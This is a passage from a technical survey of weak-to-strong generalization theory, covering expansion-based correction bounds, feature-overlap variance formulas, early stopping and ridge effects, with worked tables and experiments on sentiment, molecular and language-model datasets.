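A student whose disagreement is exactly α therefore makes no mistakes. The supervisor's mistakes follow a fixed rule, but they appear random to the student because its view contains no information about which labels are wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced it with an expansion condition between the two views. Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, dropped the two views and applied expansion to ordinary neighbourhoods. They studied models that learn from an earlier classifier's pseudolabels, and required the student to give most inputs the same label as all their neighbours.

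Wei and colleagues also assumed that the earlier classifier was wrong on less than a third of each class. If we count missing labels as mistakes, the supervisor must cover at least two thirds of the inputs. A rule based on two words covers only a small fraction. Lang and colleagues allow any amount of coverage.

### Students that are robust on average

Full robustness is also a demanding requirement. Neural networks often have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. If every input had even one adversarial neighbour, the student would not be robust at any input under the strict definition. Yet students improve on their supervisors without being trained against such examples.

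Lang and colleagues therefore call a student η-robust at an input if it labels at most a fraction η of the input's neighbours differently from the input. If the student gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of that input with probability γ, then it fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, it fails on at most 10% of inputs, even if every input has a few adversarial neighbours.

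In return, expansion has to hold in a stronger form. A set of inputs might reach many wrongly labelled ones only through a few rare neighbours, and these could be the neighbours on which the student changes its answer. Robust expansion requires the set to reach enough wrongly labelled inputs even if we ignore any group of links that makes up at most a share η of the total weight. The weight of a link is the product of the probabilities of the two inputs it joins. Both bounds then keep their form, with η-robustness and robust expansion replacing the strict versions. A larger η makes it easier for a student to qualify as robust but can lower c.

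### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a dataset with 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. Their supervisor counts how often "incredible" and "horrible" occur in a review, assigns the sentiment of the more frequent word and abstains on ties. It labels only 6% of reviews. The student is a linear classifier on fixed SentenceBERT features.

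To measure c, the researchers needed correctly labelled neighbours for the wrongly labelled reviews. A paraphrasing model first rewrote each of these reviews without either of the two words, which produced an uncovered neighbour. GPT-4 then paraphrased a random sentence of the new version to include the word that the rule associates with the true sentiment. The researchers repeated these steps until the result met their conditions. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment had not changed.

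They then trained five students, each on a random 80% of the covered training reviews. For each student, they calculated the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose generated neighbour the student classified correctly, and divided it by the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student classified correctly. Their estimate of c is the smallest of the five ratios.

This is a heuristic. The true constant is a minimum over all the students the class could produce, so trying only five tends to give too high a value. But generating only one neighbour per review gives too low a value, because a review may have other suitable neighbours. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate c reliably if one can find the set that expands least, but finding that set is computationally intractable.

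The results below are for covered reviews. Disagreement and student error are the worst values from the five runs, and the bound comes from the tighter version of the theorem.

| Covered reviews | Measured c | Supervisor's error α | Disagreement d | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

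For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error, and the student did improve. For positive reviews, the bound is above the supervisor's error, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule. The break-even condition agrees with both results: 1.5cα is 0.14 for negative reviews, which is above the student's disagreement, and 0.25 for positive reviews, which is below the student's disagreement.

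The students also improved slightly on the positive reviews, from 67.1% to 69.1% accuracy on average over the five runs, but the standard deviation was 4.6 points. This is consistent with the theory, because a bound above α does not exclude a gain.

The reported bounds leave out the term for inputs where the student is not robust, so they are not complete guarantees. For negative reviews, the full bound would still be below the supervisor's error as long as robustness failed on less than about a quarter of the reviews. The test supports the theory, but it covers only one dataset and one rule. It also needs true labels to measure α and c, so a developer without true labels could not use it to predict a gain.

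The same data show why the direction of expansion matters. Lang and colleagues' adaptation of the theorem by Wei and colleagues starts from wrongly labelled inputs and needs an expansion constant above α/(1 − α). For positive reviews, this threshold is 0.49 but the measured constant was 0.32, so the theorem does not apply.

For uncovered reviews, the relevant comparison is with guessing, which has an error of 0.5.

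| Uncovered reviews | c to correctly labelled reviews | c to wrongly labelled reviews | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Here Lang and colleagues used a version of the coverage bound with a separate constant for each kind of neighbour. Including the wrongly labelled neighbours is essential, because the weaker bound that ignores them comes to 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both worse than guessing. The bound for negative reviews is also sensitive to the student's disagreement, and would have been above 0.6 if that had been 0.13 instead of 0.12.

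Coverage expansion greatly affected accuracy over the whole test set. The SentenceBERT student averaged 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. A student that assigned one weight to each word reproduced the rule on covered reviews and called every uncovered review negative, so its accuracy was 50.1%.

### Does disagreement help or hurt?

In the misfit theorems, more disagreement means a larger guaranteed gain. In the correction bound, it means a weaker guarantee.

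In classification, a student's gain over its supervisor can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. Wherever the supervisor is wrong, the student is either wrong too or disagrees with it, so α ≤ error + d (the triangle inequality). A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 3% of inputs can therefore gain at most three percentage points. So disagreement is necessary for a gain in this theory as well.

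The correction bound rises with d because expansion guarantees only a certain number of corrections. Any disagreements beyond that number may be spoiled labels, and the bound covers the worst case, in which they all are. The table shows this for a fully robust student, again with α = 0.10 and c = 0.8. The lowest possible error is the error the student would have if as many of its disagreements as possible were corrections.

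| Disagreement d | Lowest possible error | Tighter bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.13 |

The table starts at 0.08 because a fully robust student cannot disagree less than that. Under expansion, it must correct at least a share c of the wrong labels even if it keeps every correct one, so its disagreement d is at least cα. A student at this minimum has an error of α(1 − c), so its gain is cα, the same as its disagreement.

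The misfit theorem also concerns the minimum disagreement, since its student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as its class allows. In both theories, the disagreement that remains after the best possible fit is improvement. More of this unavoidable disagreement is therefore a good sign when we compare supervisors with the same student class, as long as the assumptions hold. But among equally robust students of the same supervisor, the one that disagrees less has the better guarantee. Mulgund and Pabbaraju see their misfit result as consistent with co-training theory, which also relates accuracy to disagreement.

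Low disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only while the student stays robust. If the student lowers disagreement by memorising the supervisor's mistakes, it begins to give neighbours different labels, and the bound no longer limits its error.

### Easy and hard patterns

Expansion specifies how inputs must be connected, but not which features of real data connect them. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that inputs containing both an easy and a hard pattern provide the connection. Both models can use the easy pattern, but only the student can use the hard one, and some inputs contain just one of the two. The supervisor labels inputs with both patterns fairly accurately because it can use the easy one. The student can then learn from these labels how the hard pattern relates to the answer, and apply what it learned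 to inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

In a film review, the word "horrible" could be the easy pattern, and a description of a tedious plot could be the hard one. Reviews that contain both show the student that tedious plots go with negative reviews. It can then classify a review that describes a tedious plot without using the word "horrible".

Shin and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming that correctly labelled overlapping inputs expand to wrongly labelled inputs with only the hard pattern. Let ε be the supervisor's error on the hard-only inputs and d the student's disagreement with it there. Let m be the student's disagreement with the supervisor on the correctly labelled overlapping inputs. For a robust student,

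error on hard-only inputs ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − m).

This has the same form as the earlier equation, error = d + α − 2αk, with c(1 − m) as the guaranteed share of corrections. With ε = 0.4, d = 0.4, c = 0.8 and m = 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.19, less than half the supervisor's. The account also implies that the number of overlapping inputs, not the size of the whole dataset, determines how well the student learns the hard pattern.

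In a synthetic experiment, Shin and colleagues hid the hard features from the supervisor. They started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and gradually added overlapping ones. Most of the student's gain came on hard-only inputs. On easy-only inputs, the student was at first worse than its supervisor but caught up as the overlap grew.

Real datasets are not labelled with these categories, so the researchers estimated them. They treated inputs on which the supervisor had low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they counted an input as overlapping if its features aligned closely with those of at least one hard-only input. They then varied the proportion of overlapping inputs in the student's training data from 0% to 100%.

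Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets. On nine further datasets, a combination of handwritten rules supervised a small neural network. The students' accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlapping inputs. Students did worse than their supervisors when there were too few of these inputs or detection was very noisy, but with enough of them, some came close to the accuracy of students trained on true labels.

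The real-data experiments do not isolate the effect of overlap. As the proportion of overlapping inputs rises, the proportion of hard-only inputs, which have the least reliable labels, falls, so cleaner labels could explain part of the improvement. The synthetic experiment is better evidence for the mechanism because its gains appeared mostly where the theory predicts them.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a related case in a nonlinear model. The student learns easy, task-specific features from the supervisor and relies on its own broader pretraining for the hard features that the supervisor cannot capture.

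### Using neighbours to select labels

Lang and colleagues proposed no new training method, but later researchers have used their bounds to motivate ways of choosing training data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses both bounds to justify reducing the supervisor's error rate α while keeping the distribution of inputs similar. Keeping the distribution similar matters because discarding a label turns a covered input into an uncovered one. If a filter removes all the labels in some region, the inputs there may have no covered neighbours left, in which case the coverage bound gives no guarantee for them.

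*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) extends the tighter correction bound to labels that are only probably right. Its student scores each step of a written argument about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic judges label each step correct or incorrect by majority vote. The bound keeps its form, except that each label has a probability of being right instead of being classed as right or wrong, and α becomes the average probability that a label is wrong. The bound assumes that these probabilities are accurate and that neighbouring steps have the same true label wherever the student is robust.

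Chan and colleagues chose training labels by measuring how much the judges agreed on each step and, on average, on its 20 nearest neighbours. They tested the students on a type of cell absent from the training data. Steps with high agreement on both measures made up about 62% of the labels, and training on these alone gave an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 64%, nearly the same as training on all the labels. Steps on which the judges disagreed, but whose neighbours had high agreement, were poor training data by themselves, but adding them to the high-agreement steps improved the results.

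This pattern fits the idea that reliable labels help a student interpret doubtful ones nearby. But if the judges all make the same mistake on a group of similar steps, both measures will be high even though their labels are wrong. Choosing neighbours using some kinds of biological data made the doubtful steps more useful than choosing them by wording alone, while other biological measures helped less.

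Filtering and synthetic data can make it hard to tell how much a student has corrected on its own. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, trained a student to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brains, using labels from a general-purpose segmentation model that cannot handle overlapping nuclei. They report both pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion. But before training, they removed duplicate and merged outlines and created artificial overlaps by pasting one nucleus onto another. They also excluded outlines with dents, a typical sign of overlap, from the part of the training that teaches shape. The student therefore learned about overlapping nuclei partly from examples the researchers had constructed, and the correction bound does not account for this information.

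## Filtering random error: feature overlap, label count and early stopping

So far, a student has avoided a supervisor's error either because its features cannot express the error or because correct labels on similar inputs contradict it. But part of a supervisor's error is random and would have been different with another training sample or other random features. A student can filter out much of this error during training, sometimes even when it could represent all of it.

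The results below average over such accidents, so they describe what to expect before we know which supervisor we have.

### Noise in shared and unshared features

Dong and colleagues calculate how much of the supervisor's variance the student inherits when both models fit a linear function of fixed features. Six numbers determine the answer:

- σ², the variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels;
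- n, the number of labelled examples on which the supervisor trains;
- N, the number of pseudolabels on which the student trains;
- d_w, the number of independent features that the supervisor uses;
- d_s, the number that the student uses;
- d_sw, the overlap between the two sets.

If each feature is either shared or unshared, the overlap is the number of shared features. Otherwise it is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature spaces, so that partly aligned directions count as fractions. For Gaussian features and no regularization,

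supervisor's variance = σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1),

student's variance = σ² [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)] / (n − d_w − 1).

The first term in the square brackets is the noise in shared features. The student copies this noise in full, and more pseudolabels do not reduce it. The second term is the noise in features that only the supervisor uses. Like the mistakes about car design in the earlier example, it acts as fresh random noise on the pseudolabels. When a model fits d_s coefficients to N labels with noise variance v, each coefficient adds about v/N to the model's error, for a total of v × d_s/N. The unshared noise is therefore reduced to a fraction d_s/N of its original size.

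If σ² = 0.01, d_w = 200 and d_s = 100, as in Dong and colleagues' simulations, and n = 401, then n − d_w − 1 = 200 and the supervisor's variance is 0.01. The formula gives the following variances for the student.

| Shared features | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00145 | 0.00060 | 0.00050 |
| 90 | 0.00505 | 0.00456 | 0.00450 |

The student ends up with a twentieth of its supervisor's variance when they share ten features, and almost half when they share 90. A strong model trained directly on the 401 labelled examples would have a variance of σ² d_s/(n − d_s − 1), or about 0.0033. The student with ten shared features beats this model, but the student with 90 does not, however many pseudolabels it gets. In the simulations, the student with ten shared features also beat both its supervisor and the directly trained model for moderate n and large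 N, while the student with 90 beat only its supervisor.

The formula covers only variance. The student's bias can be as large as the supervisor's bias plus the part of the target that the student's features miss. Dong and colleagues assume that both models' features express the target almost perfectly, which makes these terms small compared with the label noise. As n grows, the effect of the noise shrinks but the bias remains, and in the simulations the directly trained strong model eventually overtook the student. When they lowered the noise variance to 0.0004, about the size of the bias terms, the student sometimes did no better than its supervisor.

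They also tested the theory on estimating people's ages from photographs of their faces. Five ResNet image networks of different sizes supervised CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered was closely related to the estimated dimensions and overlap. However, the two models had different numbers of raw features, so the researchers matched them through a random rotation before measuring the overlap. A random rotation doesn't show which features of the two models correspond, and the expected overlap after it depends only on how many dimensions each model uses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the number of dimensions than about the overlap.

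### Errors that the student's main features can express

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes error inheritance without separating variance from bias. It divides each model's features into a main part, which a sample of the available size represents reliably, and a remainder, which can help the model fit its training examples but barely affects its answers to new inputs.

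Let y be the list of true labels on the student's N training inputs. Let P_w be the projection onto the label patterns that the supervisor's main features can express, and P_s the same for the student. Regularization makes these projections slightly softer than the ones in earlier sections. The mean squared difference between the student and the clean-label student is then approximately

|P_s(I − P_w)y|² / N.

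The term (I − P_w)y is the part of y that the supervisor misses, and applying P_s keeps only what the student's main features can express. The result is the same inherited error, written in terms of the two models' features.

In one of their examples, the target is a random variable y with variance 1. The supervisor's main feature is a mixture, √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is unrelated to y and also has variance 1. The supervisor's best prediction works out as 0.6y + √0.24 ζ, so its error is

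−0.4y + √0.24 ζ,

with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student's main feature is y itself. It copies the first part of the error, because that part is a multiple of y, and drops the second. Its error on new inputs is therefore 0.16.

The student also has a very large number of weak noise features, which it uses to fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, including the part due to ζ. On new inputs, the weak features take new values and the fit to ζ disappears. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. A training loss near zero does not prove the student has learned to imitate its supervisor. This is consistent with the misfit theorems, which define misfit as an average over all inputs. On new inputs, the misfit in this example is 0.24, which equals the gain.

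Xue and colleagues turned their formula into a measure that needs no labels. It is the size of P_s(I − P_w) for the worst possible pattern of labels, and only the two models' representations enter it. They tested it in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors:

- 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT on the three molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues had used.
- 22 embedding models, which turn text into vectors, supervised the larger embedding model NV-Embed-v2 on two datasets of moral judgements.
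- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained all the language models' weights instead of fitting only a linear layer. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. It also distinguished between supervisors where size did not. For example, among language models with up to 8,000 internal values per input, size predicted the student's error poorly, but the measure still predicted it.

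These results extend the account beyond the linear setting of the theorem, but the measure is partly heuristic. The researchers chose by hand which features of a real model count as main ones and how strong the effective regularization is, because the theory does not specify either. Since the student stayed the same, the measure ranks supervisors by how accurate a student they produce. A supervisor can rank highly because it makes few errors, even if the student filters out no more of them than it would of another supervisor's.

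### Too few pseudolabels to copy everything

In both accounts, the supervisor and student differ in their features, a difference that Zeinalpour and Najafi removed. Their supervisor and student both fit a linear function with p coefficients, using the same inputs and the same training rule, without regularization or early stopping. When several sets of coefficients fit the training labels perfectly, the rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The supervisor fits n noisy labels, where n is smaller than p, and the student fits N pseudolabels.

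If N is at least p, the pseudolabels determine every coefficient and the student copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer pseudolabels, the student's coefficients are the projection of the supervisor's coefficients onto the N-dimensional space spanned by the student's training inputs. The student therefore loses some of the supervisor's error but also some of what the supervisor got right.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the inputs. Suppose first that all input directions have the same variance. On average the student keeps a share N/p of every direction, and expanding the square shows that

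student's error = (N/p) × supervisor's error + (1 − N/p) × error of always answering zero.

If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the student can beat its supervisor only if a model that always answered zero would too. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore treat unequal variances as essential to the mechanism. When variances differ, a student with few inputs tends to pick up the high-variance directions and miss more of the low-variance ones. It gains if the directions it mostly misses contain more of the supervisor's noise than of the signal.

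To make this exact, they set the variance of the i-th direction to i^(−α), so a larger α means a faster decline, and let p grow while n stays a fixed fraction of p. For α between 1 and 2, the student beats its supervisor if N is any fixed fraction of p below one. For α between 2 and 1 + √2, N must exceed a critical fraction of p. Different rules, which depend on the noise, apply when the number of pseudolabels is small and stays constant as p grows.

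The simulations below used p = 400 and n = 200, with 1,000 trials each. Near N = 400, the gain shrinks to zero.

| Decline α | Noise variance | Pseudolabels with which the student gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | from 18 up to p |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number below p |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | from 39 up to p |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and from 30 up to p |

The last row has a gap because two effects overlap. When the supervisor's noise is large and sits mainly in a few high-variance directions, a student with very few pseudolabels improves on the supervisor by discarding almost everything the supervisor learned. With a few more pseudolabels, the student recovers some signal, but not enough to outweigh the noise that comes with it. From about 30 pseudolabels onwards, the signal outweighs the noise and the student improves on the supervisor again.

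There is some evidence of an upper limit in language models too. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained many language models on the outputs of other models. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, adding examples beyond a certain number made the student overfit to its teacher and drove the gain towards zero. This fits the upper end of the range, but Busbridge and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

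### When the student has more features

In a second setup, Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than its supervisor. Each input has p coordinates. The target depends only on a few of them, which have high variance, and the rest have low variance. Each model receives random mixtures of the coordinates rather than the coordinates themselves, and the number of mixtures is the model's width. The supervisor has unlimited, noise-free true labels, so its errors come only from its limited width.

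The student now has a limited width and a limited number of pseudolabels. If both exceed p, it copies its supervisor exactly. If either is smaller than the number of coordinates in the target, it cannot recover the target and does worse than its supervisor. Between these extremes, the smaller of the two determines how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits, and the larger only reduces the random error of the student's own fit.

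Their formulas are exact in the limit of large p. For p = 400, a target that depends on 20 coordinates and a supervisor of width 16, the formulas give the following ranges.

| Fixed | Student gains with | Scarcer resource |
|---|---|---|
| Student width 320 | 45 to 143 pseudolabels | pseudolabels |
| Student width 320 | 649 or more pseudolabels | width |
| 200 pseudolabels | student width 26 to 94 | width |
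| 200 pseudolabels | student width above 430 | pseudolabels |

A student gains only if the smaller of its width and its number of pseudolabels lies within a limited range and the larger is large enough. A student of width 320 gains with 100 pseudolabels, loses with 300 and gains again with 700. Near 320 pseudolabels, the student has about as many labels as coefficients to fit, which makes the fit unstable and sharply raises its error. In simulations with these settings, the students' gains followed the theory closely except near this point.

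This resolves an apparent conflict with the variance formula of Dong and colleagues, in which more pseudolabels can only help. Their student has more pseudolabels than features, so its features filter the supervisor's error. When the pseudolabels filter the error instead, adding more of them lets more of the error through.

It is hard to say which case applies to a language model. It has far more adjustable weights than a typical fine-tuning task has examples, which suggests that pseudolabels are scarcer than features. But Dong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often relies on a much smaller number of effective dimensions, and by that measure features may be scarcer. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the number of weights and examples alone whether collecting more pseudolabels would help.

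The two models also differ in whether the student must be stronger than its supervisor. In the first, the student and supervisor have equal capacity, and the shortage of labels is enough for the student to gain. In the second, the student gains only if it is wider than its supervisor.

### Stopping before the student copies the errors

A student with unlimited pseudolabels and unlimited width can still filter out error if its training ends early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse this in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and trains perfectly on true labels, so it errs only because it is too narrow. The student is infinitely wide. It starts from zero and moves towards the supervisor's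 labels by gradient descent in infinitely small steps.

Such a student learns different patterns at different speeds. The supervisor's output g is a sum of components g_i, one for each pattern, and after training time t the student's output is

s = Σ (1 − e^(−ψ_i t)) g_i.

The speed ψ_i depends on how strongly the random features respond to the pattern, not on whether that part of the supervisor's output is correct. Early stopping therefore helps when the target consists of fast patterns and the supervisor's errors lie mostly in slow ones.

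Suppose the target is a fast pattern u with speed 1, and the supervisor outputs 0.9u + 0.3w, where w is a slow pattern with speed 0.01. The two patterns are orthogonal, and each has mean square 1. The supervisor's error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, and the student's error changes as follows.

| Training time | Missing part of u | Copied part of w | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
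| 5 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| unlimited | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The first part of the error falls with training time and the second rises. Oliveira and Paquette prove the same for their formulas, where the first part is the student's squared bias and the second is its variance over the supervisor's random features. With unlimited training, the student's error equals its supervisor's.

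The lowest error in the table is close to 0.01, the square of the supervisor's 0.10. This is no coincidence, because the numbers follow the pattern of any supervisor that is the best fit to the target within its own features. Such a supervisor is at right angles to its own error. If the target f has mean square 1 and the supervisor's error is L, then

E[gf] = E[g²] = 1 − L.

The supervisor thus reproduces the target at strength 1 − L, and the shortfall contributes L² to its error. The other L − L² comes from patterns unrelated to the target. A student that filters out all of these patterns and fully learns the supervisor's weakened version of the target has an error of L². The supervisor in Xue and colleagues' example is also a best fit, which is why its error was 0.4 and the student's was 0.16.

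### When the student reaches the square

A real student does not separate the two parts perfectly. Oliveira and Paquette work out whether it comes close at some stopping time, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and for ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Any function on the sphere is a sum of patterns called spherical harmonics, which have degrees 0, 1, 2 and so on and vary more rapidly as the degree rises. There are about d^k patterns of degree k, and the student needs a training time of about d^(k+1) to learn them.

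Suppose the target is a single pattern of degree k₀ and the supervisor has d^α neurons. If α is larger than k₀, the supervisor can learn the target, and its error L is of order d^(−(α − k₀)). A student that stops training soon after learning degree k₀ has an error of order L², the lowest order any stopping time can reach. If α is at most k₀, neither the supervisor nor the student learns the target.

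The student's error stays of order L² as long as it stops before learning patterns beyond the midpoint between k₀ and α, so the stopping time does not have to be exact. After that, the improvement gradually shrinks, and it disappears once the student learns patterns of degree α or higher, where most of the supervisor's error lies. The table below shows these phases for a target of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁷ neurons. It omits odd degrees above 1 because ReLU networks of this kind cannot represent them.

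| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (target not yet learned) |
| 2 or 4 | d⁻¹⁰, the square of the supervisor's error |
| 6 | d⁻⁷ |
| 8 or more | d⁻⁵, the same as the supervisor's error |

Targets with several components are harder because each component has its own best stopping time. If the supervisor can learn all of them, stopping between the target's highest degree and α still guarantees an improvement that grows with d, but the student's error may be larger than the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which a supervisor with d⁵ neurons learns a large component of degree 2 and a very small one of degree 4. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors of degree 4. The supervisor's error is of order d⁻³, and the best student's is of order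 d⁻⁵ rather than d⁻⁶. Components that the supervisor never learned set a separate limit that early stopping cannot remove.

These results are about idealised formulas for the errors. Oliveira and Paquette derived the formulas for features with Gaussian coordinates and assume, without proof, that they remain accurate for ReLU networks. Simulations with a target of degree 2, d³ neurons and up to 28 dimensions matched them closely. The analysis also assumes that the student has infinite width, unlimited unlabelled inputs and a fixed first layer. Its most direct practical implication is that the best stopping time depends on the target. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels would see the training loss fall steadily, and would need at least a few clean labels to find the point at which the student's true error begins to rise.

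### Correcting a supervisor that lacks regularization

Early stopping keeps the student's weights small because they start from zero. Ridge regression does so explicitly by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Moniri and Hassani study a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, with penalties λ_t and λ_s. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the number of dimensions d grows in proportion to the numbers of labels. If the supervisor trains on n labels with noise variance σ², the best λ_t in this setting is σ²d/n.

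Their theorem depends on how the supervisor's actual penalty, λ_t, compares with this best value. If λ_t is at or above it, no student penalty leads to an improvement. If λ_t is below it, the supervisor has fitted too much noise, and the student can remove some of that noise by shrinking the coefficients further. When the student has more pseudolabels than dimensions, any sufficiently small positive λ_s works. When it has fewer, it already loses some information, so it gains only if the noise and sample sizes meet an additional condition and λ_s is within a certain range.

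With unlimited pseudolabels, the student simply divides every coefficient of its supervisor by 1 + λ_s, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the target's coefficients have a sum of squares of 1, let σ² = 1 and n = 3d, and suppose the supervisor uses no penalty. The noise in its coefficients then has a sum of squares of 0.5, and this is its error. If the student multiplies the coefficients by c = 1/(1 + λ_s), its error is

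(1 − c)² + 0.5c².

The first term is lost signal and the second is remaining noise. Their sum is smallest at c = 2/3, or λ_s = 0.5, where it equals 0.33. Any λ_s between 0 and 2 gives some improvement, and a value above 2 removes too much signal.

A supervisor trained with the best penalty, here 1/3, would have had an error of 0.30. The student therefore makes up for most of the supervisor's missing regularization, but training the supervisor properly would have worked better. If the supervisor's penalty is too strong, the student can't correct it, because the supervisor's coefficients are already too small and the student can only shrink them further.

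This is compatible with the finding that, when all directions have equal variance, a shortage of pseudolabels cannot help unless the supervisor is worse than always answering zero. The two students shrink the coefficients differently. Measured by sums of squares, multiplying every coefficient by 2/3 leaves 4/9 of the noise and adds an error equal to 1/9 of the signal. Keeping a random two thirds of the directions leaves 2/3 of the noise and loses 1/3 of the signal.

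In the ridge model, the student has the same features as its supervisor and outperforms it only because the supervisor was poorly trained. Part of a measured gain may therefore have little to do with the student's strength, so a fair experiment should tune the supervisor carefully first. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor if its penalty differs between directions in a way that suits the target. They suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could have this effect in practice.

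### Students that learn their own features

All the theorems so far in this section assume linear models or fixed features. Dong and colleagues and Xue and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that fine-tuning changes large models only slightly, so that they behave almost like linear models whose features are the gradients of the pretrained network. But Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues found much larger gains from fine-tuning the whole network than from training only a linear layer. Some of the improvement in language models may therefore come from changes in the features, which these theorems leave out.

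*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that does learn its features. Each input has three patches, such as parts of a photograph. Two contain signals about the true class, and the third contains random noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The supervisor is a linear network that is no better than guessing on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer ReLU network that can in principle classify every input correctly.

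The outcome again depends on the amount of data. With relatively few pseudolabels, the student fits them all, including the wrong ones, and depending on how many there are, it either still becomes nearly optimal through benign overfitting or does badly on new inputs. With abundant pseudolabels, Oh and colleagues prove that the student reaches a test error near zero early in training, while it still disagrees with a substantial share of its supervisor's labels. The student learns the signals before it memorises the noise because signals recur across inputs, whereas each noise patch is new.

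When they continued training until the student fitted every pseudolabel, its test error rose back almost to the supervisor's. Early stopping can therefore also matter in a network that learns its own features, although this finding comes from experiments, not from the theorem. The theorem covers only small networks and artificial data, and it requires enough inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, the same kind of overlap that Shin and colleagues identified.

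## Errors a student provably keeps

A student keeps its supervisor's errors when nothing distinguishes them from correct labels. Theorists have proved several versions of this result, each under assumptions that might not hold for a different kind of training.

### Systematic errors the student can represent

Suppose a supervisor grades essays and adds a point for every hundred words, whatever their quality. Its labels are f + e, where f is the deserved grade and e is the bonus for length. A linear student with essay length among its features can represent e exactly. Least-squares training projects the labels onto the student class, and projection leaves e unchanged:

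s = P(f + e) = Pf + e.

The student's mean squared error is therefore |e|² + |Qf|², which is at least as large as its supervisor's. If the student can also represent f, it fits the labels perfectly once it has enough of them to determine its coefficients, and adding more has no effect. Regularization could lower the error somewhat by shrinking the bonus, but it would also shrink the deserved part of the grade.

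In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They took the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on the first k features. A student with more features than its supervisor could copy the supervisor perfectly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions for the students. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right.

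The researchers then replaced these labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the same error rate. The students were much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the random noise but kept the systematic errors.

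Replacing least squares with another method does not solve the problem by itself. A perfect supervisor would also give the labels f + e if longer essays deserved higher grades. A method that uses only the labels must therefore produce the same student s whether the true grades are f or f + e. The distances from s to f and from s to f + e add up to at least |e|, so in at least one of these cases the student's mean squared error is at least |e|²/4.

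Only information from outside the labels can show which case is real. If we know the error is some multiple of essay length, one noise-free clean label reveals the multiple. If the error could be any combination of the student's p features, we need p such labels. A student that can represent the target could learn it from those p labels without a supervisor.

### A topic mislabelled throughout

The correction bound for classification relies on wrongly labelled inputs having correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose a supervisor labels every positive review of a horror film as negative, because it treats words like "gruesome" as complaints, and labels all other positive reviews correctly. If neighbours are paraphrases, each neighbour of a mislabelled review is also a positive horror review, so it is mislabelled too. A student that recognises the genre can therefore copy the supervisor and still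 give every review the same label as its neighbours.

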